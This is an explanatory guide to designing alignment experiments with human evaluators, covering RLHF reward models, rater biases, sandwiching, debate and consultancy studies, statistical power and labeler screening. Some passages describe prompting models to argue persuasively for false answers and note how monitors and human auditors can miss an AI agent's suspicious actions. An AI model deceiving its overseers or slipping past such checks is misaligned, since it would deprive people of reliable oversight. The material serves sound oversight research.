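# Working with human evaluators in alignment experiments

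## What human evaluators do in alignment experiments

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want. Much of its experimental work depends on evaluators (also called raters, labelers or annotators), who read and judge what a model produces.

Evaluators can have two different roles. They can supply the training signal, meaning the scores or labels that a model learns to do well on. They can also be the subjects of the experiment, in which case researchers give them a model to supervise, withhold the correct answer, and measure how often they accept something false or reject something true. The same judgment can serve either purpose, but training requires many judgments and can tolerate some noise, while an oversight experiment can use far fewer if the researchers know which ones were right.

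Both roles appear in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that starts from Irving and Askell's 2019 call for experiments with people. The agenda adds a variant of the second role, in which people stand in for language models that can't yet carry out a proposed oversight method. This lets researchers learn about the method's flaws before models are good enough to exploit them.

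### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with a model already trained on example answers to follow instructions reasonably well, and then proceeds in four steps.

1. Engineers give the model a prompt and sample several outputs. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ.
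2. An evaluator decides which output is better. One such judgment between two outputs is a comparison.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the evaluators' comparisons.
4. Training changes the original model so that its outputs earn higher numbers from the reward model.

About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, according to *Lecture 18* of a Brandeis University course on annotation (Zhao, 2026). They wrote ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000. Step 4 then used about 31,000 prompts and no evaluators, because a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings scored the outputs.

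The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four outputs yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers put all the pairs from a prompt into training as a single unit, which reduced the risk that the reward model would overfit to those few outputs.

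Step 3 needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, traces the usual rule to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the score rA and output B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that evaluators prefer the first output. If they prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, so rA − rB = ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% preference corresponds to ln 9, or about 2.2. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a reward of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another output's reward.

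Engineers fit the reward model by minimizing a penalty, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 when the evaluator picks A and 1.39 when the evaluator picks B. This gap gives the smallest total penalty when evaluators pick A three times as often as B. The reward model therefore learns how often people choose an option, whatever their reasons, and this includes the choices they make by mistake.

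The formula also assumes that one number per output can account for all the choices. If evaluators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time, every gap in score would have to be 1.1. But the three gaps must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Lambert thinks essentially none of the conditions that would justify a single score hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles, and mix many qualities into one verdict. Engineers accept this because training can maximise a single number.

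In step 4, training rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from (the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance). The reward model has only seen comparisons between outputs of a certain kind. As Zhao points out, the outputs change during training, so the reward model ends up scoring text that it never learned to judge. Laboratories deal with this by asking evaluators for new comparisons. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses the value of comparisons between outputs of the current family of models and mentions 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2.

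Some methods do not use a reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The evaluators' job is unchanged, but Zhao notes that biases in their judgments are harder to find without a separate reward model to inspect.

### Errors, and experiments on oversight

Random errors are mistakes that fall in no consistent direction, such as clicking the wrong box late in a shift. They average out over enough judgments. If 11 evaluators each have an independent 75% chance of picking the better answer, a majority vote picks it about 97% of the time.

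A systematic error falls in a consistent direction, as when evaluators keep choosing the more confident of two answers even though it is false. If each of the 11 evaluators has a 75% chance of making this error, the same majority vote endorses the false answer about 97% of the time, and adding evaluators raises that percentage. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add effects that psychologists know well from other settings: an irrelevant third option can shift a preference between two others, and people often stop looking once they find something good enough. They also say that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. It's reasonable to expect the same distortions when someone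 compares two long chatbot answers, but their size is mostly unknown.

To count evaluators' errors, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the evaluators. Much of the evaluation work used for RLHF has no ground truth. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Oversight experiments have to use tasks with known answers, and researchers then have to treat the results as evidence about tasks without them. This is a weakness, and it's hard to see how to avoid it.

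The hardest work to evaluate has a right answer that evaluators can't recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the use of AI agents for alignment research, where many tasks call for judgment and are difficult to supervise. The paper argues that a person's approval doesn't indicate that the output is correct on such tasks, so direct training on human feedback isn't enough. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

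Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models that know more or can do more than the people themselves. In an example from AISI, a model writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. One such method would be to have a second AI system point out likely bugs. The general idea is to break a hard judgment into easier ones that people can make reliably.

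Sandwiching is a way to test these methods without waiting for a model that is more capable than every human. Non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts check the result. For instance, people without medical training might use a chatbot to answer clinical questions, and physicians then mark the answers. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups.

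In debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers, and an evaluator, called the judge, hears the arguments and chooses between the answers. For example, one debater might claim that a character in a long story lied and the other that he told the truth, while the judge hasn't read the story. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which in the usual version is wrong half the time. In the example, the judge would hear only the case that the character lied and would have to decide whether to believe it. Without this comparison, a good score for debate might only mean that judges do better after listening to someone who has read the story.

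Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods will carry over to the hardest tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that existing protocols, including debate, can deal well with correlated evidence, where several findings seem to confirm one another but share the same flaw.

### How people and AI systems divide the rating in 2026

In the InstructGPT pipeline, people wrote the example answers and made the comparisons. AI systems now do much of both, though Lambert's *Lecture 7* reports that the division of work varies by stage. AI-generated text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers used at the start of training. For comparisons, academic work finds that AI judgments perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the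 judging, but benchmarks and correct labels still depend on people.

Cost explains a good part of the change. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, and that an AI comparison costs less than one cent, at least a hundred times less. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early arguments about AI feedback, that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise but more bias. If so, collecting more AI labels won't remove their bias. The rule is informal, and the long list of systematic human errors casts doubt on the claim that human judgments have little bias, so it is safer to read the rule as only comparing the two sources.

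The practical compromise, as summarised by Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, is to send hard or sensitive cases to people and rely on AI for volume. Lambert cites 2025 research by Miranda and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in support of this kind of split, but adds that no study has established the right balance between the two across all domains.

AI laboratories have published little about their own use of human evaluators. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). It also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, and cites an automated behavioral audit to support its claim that Opus 5 is its most aligned model. Its description of the crowd workers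 doesn't include their number or their share of the judgments. Lambert's account of the industry is probably the best public one, though it comes from one person. He writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

One reason to keep human evaluators, at a hundred times the price of AI ones, is that somebody has to define what counts as good. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a model compares outputs against a written list of principles (16 by Zhao's count), and human effort moves from labeling outputs to writing the principles.

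Bridgers, Jain, Greig and Shah, in *Human AI complementarity*, argue that this dependence on people is a matter of definition. If no person would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, then the action isn't in line with human values, however well an AI system reasons about them. Rather than rely on snap preferences, they would have selected and trained people deliberate over a proposed set of principles with AI help. A commenter on their post accepts that people are the source of information about human values but denies that people must stay in the loop, because a good enough AI could accurately predict a committee's verdict without anyone convening it. That may be right in principle, but it depends on the predictions being accurate, and the obvious way to establish that is to convene real committees some of the time and compare their verdicts with the predictions.

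AI raters in general also need checking, which is the other reason to keep human evaluators. An early example is AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that used language models to simulate human feedback. By Zhao's figures, its simulated judgments agreed with human ones about 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 66% of the time. The simulation cost roughly $600, compared with $13,000 for human feedback. But the AI judges also favoured long answers and their own outputs, and an agreement rate can hide consistent biases like these. Newer models may be less biased, or biased differently, but finding out still requires human judgments.

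People check actions as well as answers. AISI expects that when automated monitors flag an AI agent's behaviour as suspicious, any response with significant downsides will eventually need a person to confirm it. It warns that auditors will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare exception when almost all the activity they see is harmless.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, makes the broadest current case for studying evaluators. They argue that human judgments enter at every stage, from curating data and learning preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them at work, and that researchers have studied the psychology of those judgments remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks. Judgment is biased and shifts with context. Values are plural and contested, so two careful evaluators can disagree without either being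 mistaken. Attention and throughput are limited, while models produce ever more behaviour to monitor. People are also limited in counterfactual reasoning, which they need to judge what would have happened if the model had acted differently. And evaluators can verify only as much as their expertise allows. The paper proposes a research programme, and experiments are needed to show how much each bottleneck matters. The limit on expertise is the easiest to build into an experiment, because researchers can choose a task whose answers they know and their evaluators don't.

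## Choosing the task, the expertise gap and the baseline

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide whether they need human evaluators, how they will know the right answers, and how much less the evaluators should know than the model. They also have to choose a baseline, because evaluators who never check anything can still score well if the model they supervise is usually right.

### Real or simulated evaluators

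Simulated evaluators cost little and answer at once. For RLHF, researchers can take a task with a built-in score, such as a video game, and generate comparisons by always preferring the behaviour that scored higher. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues recommend this as a core part of testing in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, since it allows many cheap experiments and fair comparisons between algorithms. But simulated evaluators never get tired, misunderstand the task or respond late. Late responses can disrupt training, as happened in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues when one labeler departed from the usual schedule.

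In oversight experiments, the simulated evaluator is usually a language model weaker than the one it judges. Some studies have used both human and simulated judges, which gives an idea of how well the simulated ones predict people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that people answered 60% of questions correctly without hearing any arguments, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Language-model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. The order was the same, but debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with simulated judges and only 10 with people.

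More recent results differ in direction as well as size. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The title's claim about AI judges needs some care, because even if these two models were weaker than the debaters, they already knew most of the answers and the people didn't. The researchers also tried several ways of giving the models mistaken starting beliefs, but in most settings debate still produced no gain comparable to people's.

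It's hard to use a capable model as a non-expert judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a report on two pilot experiments at New York University, explains that the better a model is at judging arguments, the more likely it is to know the answer already. It would therefore have to imitate a smart person who had never learned to code.

Simulation is enough for testing software and prompts, and for discarding protocols that fail even with a patient judge. It's also the right choice for research on AI judges themselves, such as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's (2026) study of when debate helps a weaker model. But a claim that people can supervise a system has to be tested with human participants.

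### Where the correct answers come from

The easiest way to get ground truth is to use an existing test with an answer key. Researchers can check code by running it. For questions about a text, they can let the model read the text and either hide it from the evaluators or give them too little time to finish it.

Existing questions often need to be changed because participants may be able to look up the answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reworded questions on law and surgery from published materials and added irrelevant details. Experts checked that each question still had one clear answer, and the researchers confirmed that a Google search for the new version didn't lead to the original.

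Open-ended work has no answer key, so experts have to assess the result. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert who wants a piece of software works with a model to write a document describing what it should do. An expert evaluates the document but does not help write it. The measure of success is how close non-experts come to the result that expert supervision would achieve. This setup is much closer to real use than a multiple-choice test, but it requires expert time on every trial, and disagreements among the experts affect the measurement.

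Some tasks are too broad for any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using complementary labels, which rule out an answer without giving the right one. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. These labels can still be used to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, and a right answer never will. If 8% of the model's answers match, the model is wrong on about 24% of the questions. This estimate is noisier than one from ordinary labels, so the paper also combines many complementary labels with a few ordinary ones. The calculation in this example assumes that experts choose at random.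 If they tend to rule out obviously wrong options that the model would never choose either, the model will look better than it is.

An answer key also can't show whether an evaluator was right for the right reason. Someone who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless step on line 3, and misses the real mistake on line 9, gets full credit. That luck may not hold on harder problems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five datasets in which long solutions come with expert verification or with information about the specific error. After removing unreliable items, they contain:

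- 222 solutions to medical exam questions
- 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions (from GPQA, a benchmark)
- 190 solutions to problems that apply mathematical theorems
- 1,266 arguments for and against Python programs
- 372 solutions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with expert labels on about 4,000 individual sentences

One subset of the Python data consists of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify the bug. This subset directly tests whether a judge follows the reasoning. However, many of the errors in the collection are artificial, because experts wrote them or models inserted them on request. Mistakes that models make on their own may be easier or harder to spot.

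### Sandwiching and its first test

Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. In the full version, non-experts prompt or train a model until they are convinced it does the task reliably, without using help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then compare the result with a model they have supervised themselves. If it falls short, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, since there will be no experts to consult about a model that outperforms everyone.

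*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the idea at Anthropic. The researchers simplified it by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by using answer keys in place of the experts.

Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

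The data-labeling company Surge AI supplied five participants for each task, who earned at least $20 an hour. Each answered 100 questions with help from the model, a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, and then a different 100 without it. Participants could question the model for as long as they liked, within the five-minute limit on QuALITY, and could reset the conversation if they thought the model was defending an earlier mistake. They gave a confidence rating with each answer and then saw the correct answer.

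The researchers left out one participant from each group who had beaten the model and so did not count as a non-expert under the design. Without help, the one excluded from MMLU had scored 84%, compared with an average of 57% for the other four, and the one excluded from QuALITY had scored 89%, compared with 49% for the others. The table gives the accuracies Bowman and colleagues report for the remaining participants and the model.

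| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, confidence-weighted vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five answered questions first | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
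| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 points better than the model's best result on either task, and 18 to 28 points better than they did alone. They also became too confident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

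Leaving out the two strongest participants makes the help look more valuable. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%. The researchers acknowledge this selection effect and consider it unavoidable. They also note that participants saw the correct answer after each question, whereas in real oversight nobody can tell them whether their method is working. This feedback seems to have mattered little, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

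On MMLU, people alone had exactly the same average score as the model when asked directly, and their weighted vote matched the model's best result. The model's knowledge on this task was different from the participants' but no greater.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that the way participants questioned the model had helped. Participants described asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, testing each option separately as true or false, and requesting quotations from the story. If these techniques were what helped, one might expect longer conversations to have produced better results.

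In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the MMLU transcripts and found that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. An unpublished replication with a stronger model found the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

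The reanalysis suggests that participants used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The transcripts can't prove this. People ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so more questioning would go with more wrong answers even if it helped a little. The main test also treats 399 conversations as independent although they came from four people. Still, the strategy can account for the result without any skill at catching the model's mistakes, which is reason enough not to read the MMLU figures as evidence of oversight.

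Some arithmetic shows how well it can work. Let k be the share of questions that a person answers without the model, a the person's accuracy on those, and m the model's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on all questions. Together they reach

accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × m

which is better than the model alone by k × (a − m).

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and would have to guess on the others. Alone, the person gets 55 right, the 40 they know plus a quarter of the remaining 60. A model with 60% accuracy gets 60 right. If the person uses the model's answers for the 60 questions they don't know, they get 36 of those right, for a total of 76. That is very close to the MMLU result, and it doesn't require anyone to check the model's claims.

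If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the pair scores 97%, and the person's contribution shrinks from 16 points to 2. If people are also right on only 90% of the questions they feel sure about, the pair scores 93%, which is worse than the model alone. On questions that are too hard for the person, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for, k is zero and the person catches none of the model's errors.

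On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy (4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before incorrect ones). Participants hadn't read the story, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, yet they outperformed the model by 10 points. They probably checked its claims, since the text was on the screen and they could search it for the names and quotations the model gave them. This is better evidence of oversight than the MMLU result, but it depends on having a source that settles the question.

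Given the chance, people will do a task themselves rather than supervise an AI doing it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests by hand and comparing their marks with the system's. That is a sensible way to check work you could have done yourself, but an experiment that allows it measures how well participants grade rather than how well they oversee the system.

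### The NYU code-debate pilots

The New York University team wanted an expertise gap too large for this. They recruited people with no programming experience and showed them a short function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of which was correct. Two models debated which output was correct, or a single consultant argued for one output, chosen at random. The judges could ask questions and search the web.

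Two pilots had five participants each. Every participant judged two debates and two consultancies, which gave 10 of each per pilot, all on the same four questions. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy functions, and the second used Claude 3 Opus and harder ones. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in both pilots, and in 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second.

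The dishonest consultants were so unconvincing that they gave the answer away, which made debate look worse by comparison. A consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so judges who can't tell good arguments from bad ones should score around 50%, whether they guess or always believe the consultant. A score of 10 out of 10 means that no consultant defending a false answer fooled a judge. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it.

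Debate is meant to protect judges from a persuasive liar. These pilots didn't have one, so they couldn't test whether debate works, and the report states explicitly that the outcome isn't a negative result for debate. The difference in scores was also tiny. If the two formats had been equally good, both mistakes in the first pilot would have fallen among the debates by chance about 24% of the time. Both mistakes also concerned the same question.

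The models had been trained to be helpful and honest, which made it hard to get them to argue well for false answers. When asked to justify a false output, GPT-4 Turbo appealed to the function's "abstract" logic and to a metaphorical reading of the code. One debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. Harder questions reduced these problems but led the honest debaters to make mistakes too. Giving the models a step-by-step record of the program's execution, with a falsified version for the dishonest side, made little difference. The judges were also less helpless than intended, and one found the answer by working through the computation step by step.

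The team dropped the project in this form and recommended training models specifically to argue well for false answers. Later work made more progress with prompting alone. Carro and colleagues worried that their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, would drift toward arguing for the truth, so they required every argument to follow a consistent general position. For example, a debater defending a false claim about US policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue throughout as if no such aircraft had ever existed. The accuracy of people who heard a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, about what one would expect from judges who can't tell when an adviser is wrong.

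Another solution is to give the debaters information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues let their debaters read a story that the judges couldn't see. This produces a real gap, but an honest debater can close it by quoting the story. A quotation helps a judge much less if they lack the skill to understand it, which was the situation the NYU team had hoped to study.

Researchers should use a pilot to check that participants working alone do clearly worse than the model, and that a consultant arguing for a wrong answer often convinces judges. If judges nearly always reject the wrong answer, the researchers need a different task or a more persuasive model before they compare oversight methods.

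### The deference baseline

Blind trust is easy to detect in consultancy because it leads to a score of about 50%. Outside such experiments, a model gives the answer it considers best and is usually right more often than that. The deference baseline is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by always accepting the model's answer, which is the model's own accuracy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a group that scores 73% has done slightly worse than this baseline.

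Even then, the overall score leaves out most of what matters. The table uses invented figures to show three ways of evaluating a model that is right on 75% of items.

| Evaluators | Accuracy where the model is right | Accuracy where the model is wrong | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0.43 |
| Group A | 90% | 22% | 73% | 0.56 |
| Group B | 80% | 52% | 73% | 0.65 |

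Groups A and B have the same overall accuracy, but Group B catches more than twice as many of the model's errors and also rejects twice as many of its correct answers. Which group is better depends on how harmful a missed error is. For a safety review, Group B is probably better, and both groups may be better than the evaluators who always accept, even though those evaluators have the highest overall accuracy. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for items where the model is right and items where it is wrong.

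The last column, macro-F1, is meant to summarise this in one number. The F1 score for a type of verdict combines how often judges give that verdict when they should with how often it is right when they give it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Elasky and his co-authors use it in *When does debate help a weak judge?* because consultancy can make judges more inclined to agree, and accuracy alone can hide the direction of their mistakes. Macro-F1 penalises blind acceptance, but two separate percentages are easier to interpret.

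Experimenters also have to decide how often the model should be wrong. A 50% error rate lets them measure performance equally precisely on items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. But participants then have little reason to trust the model, and Recchia and colleagues point out that this design can't show what happens when people know a system is usually right, which is the real danger. If the model is right 95% of the time, the trust is realistic, but 100 items contain only five errors to catch. Recchia and colleagues settled on 75% accuracy and told participants that the model was right most of the time. In their first experiment, the two groups of assisted participants scored 69% and 73%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

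In a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people and AI systems together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI system was better alone, the combination usually did worse than the AI system. However, the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Researchers also need to know how evaluators would have done without help. Some researchers have a separate group answer the questions unaided. Carro and colleagues instead asked each participant for an answer before and after the debate, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Comparing the two answers shows how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled, which a separate group can't show. But asking for an answer first may itself affect the outcome. Bowman and colleagues cite research by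 Bansal and colleagues in which teams did worse if the AI system presented its answer before the person had tried the problem. A study that asks for a first answer in every condition can't measure the effect of asking.

### How many people and how many judgments

Suppose an oversight method raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (the power of the study) and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. With independent judgments, each group needs approximately

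n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle part measures how much single judgments vary. Because the difference is squared, a method that improves accuracy by 5 points needs roughly four times as many judgments as one that improves it by 10.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, since some people are better or more careful than others. The usual correction is to multiply the number of judgments needed by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If each person judges 10 items and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 290 × 1.9, or about 550 judgments, from 55 people.

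Giving each person more items helps only up to a point, because a group needs at least 29 people however many items they do. With 100 items each, the design effect is 10.9 and a group needs about 3,160 judgments, which takes 32 people. At this correlation, the 400 assisted judgments that Bowman and colleagues collected from four people on each task would be equivalent to about 37 independent ones. The same four people also worked without the model, so some of the differences between individuals cancel out, but four people are too few to show much about how others would do.

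Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each participant a single debate. This also kept participants from carrying suspicions or habits from one debate to the next, but it meant that each person read the instructions for only one debate. Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, gave each participant in their main experiment 48 questions. Their planning simulation estimated that 106 people would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions per person. Their planned test compared participants' total scores, so each person counted once.

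Repeat participation is easy to overlook when it isn't planned. In the fact-checking experiments described in *Human AI complementarity*, each condition had its own participants, but the same person could take part in an experiment more than once. An analysis of such data has to track which sessions came from the same person.

Questions can cause the same trouble. The 40 judgments in the NYU pilots covered eight questions, and one confusing function accounted for both errors in the first pilot. *FindTheFlaws* has many labeled sentences for each question, and Recchia and colleagues allow for this when calculating the uncertainty of their results. One way is to resample whole questions, with all their sentences, and see how much the result varies.

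Researchers should report results separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong, which increases all these numbers. To detect an improvement from 70% to 80% in how often evaluators catch the model's errors, each group needs 290 independent judgments of items where the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on a quarter of the items, each group needs 1,160 judgments in total, before any correction for repeated judgments by the same person.

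## Choosing and recruiting evaluators

Once researchers know how many judgments they need, they can hire crowdworkers, train a small team, pay specialists in the subject, or make the judgments themselves. The choice affects the budget and the error rate. If they use the judgments to train a model, it also affects whose preferences the model learns.

### Four sources of evaluators

Crowdworkers take on short paid tasks through an online platform. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, a 2025 alignment experiment, used a platform called CloudResearch Connect to collect written answers to 1,000 instructions, as well as comparisons. For the written part, each worker received 15 tasks mixed with three screening tasks in the same format. The screening tasks were to count the Rs in "strawberry", work out what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns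 in 50 minutes, and say what to cook with eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil. Such questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't show whether someone can judge a difficult answer, and a worker who pasted them into a current chatbot would probably pass.

A small pool of trained evaluators costs more to set up, but researchers can get to know its members and correct misunderstandings as they arise. Specialists can find mistakes that other people would miss even if they were careful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation, such as checking medical advice, but says crowdsourcing is often the only feasible option for large sets of preferences.

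Researchers know best what they want to measure, so they are useful for writing test items and settling unclear cases. But their judgments are weak evidence for their own hypothesis because they know which result they hope for.

| Evaluators | Cost and speed | Accuracy | Whose views count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Cheap and fast | Good enough for simple preferences, poor on specialist content | Platform users, or a broader sample if researchers recruit one |
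| Small trained pool | Slow to set up, then steady | Good grasp of the instructions, no special subject knowledge | A few dozen people whom the researchers picked |
| Domain experts | Expensive and slow | Best on factual questions in their own field | Members of one profession |
| The researchers | No recruitment, but little time to spare | Best grasp of the criteria, but not neutral | The research team |

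### How OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI chose the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and from the data-labeling company Scale AI. Some of the prompts would concern sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would recognise harmful content and handle it well. They used four tests:

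1. Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and outputs, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political material. The researchers had labeled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
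3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced response. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, and it wanted a team that could cover many areas between them.

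The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The self-assessment had no obvious pass mark, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

Soft limits make sense because short tests are noisy. Suppose a ranking test had 40 independent items and a strict pass mark of 75%. A candidate who agrees with the researchers on 70% of items in the long run would have about a 31% chance of passing, while one who agrees on 80% would have about a 16% chance of failing.

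Two of the tests measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, and the third used their ratings. Someone who consistently found jokes about religion more offensive than the researchers did would lose points, even if many readers shared that reaction. The screening therefore selected for attentiveness and good writing, but also for judgments similar to those of the team doing the hiring.

It's unclear how much the screening improved the data. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them and used none of their work for training. This second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, and its members agreed with one another at least as often. However, the gap between the two models was large enough that most people would probably have noticed it. The comparison also provides little evidence about how well unscreened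 contractors judge responses to sensitive prompts, which were the reason for the screening.

In another test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and did almost as well on the group left out, with 69.6% accuracy. However, all the groups had followed the same instructions.

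OpenAI has released less about its later labelers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no further information about how OpenAI hired or prepared labelers for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

### What expertise adds

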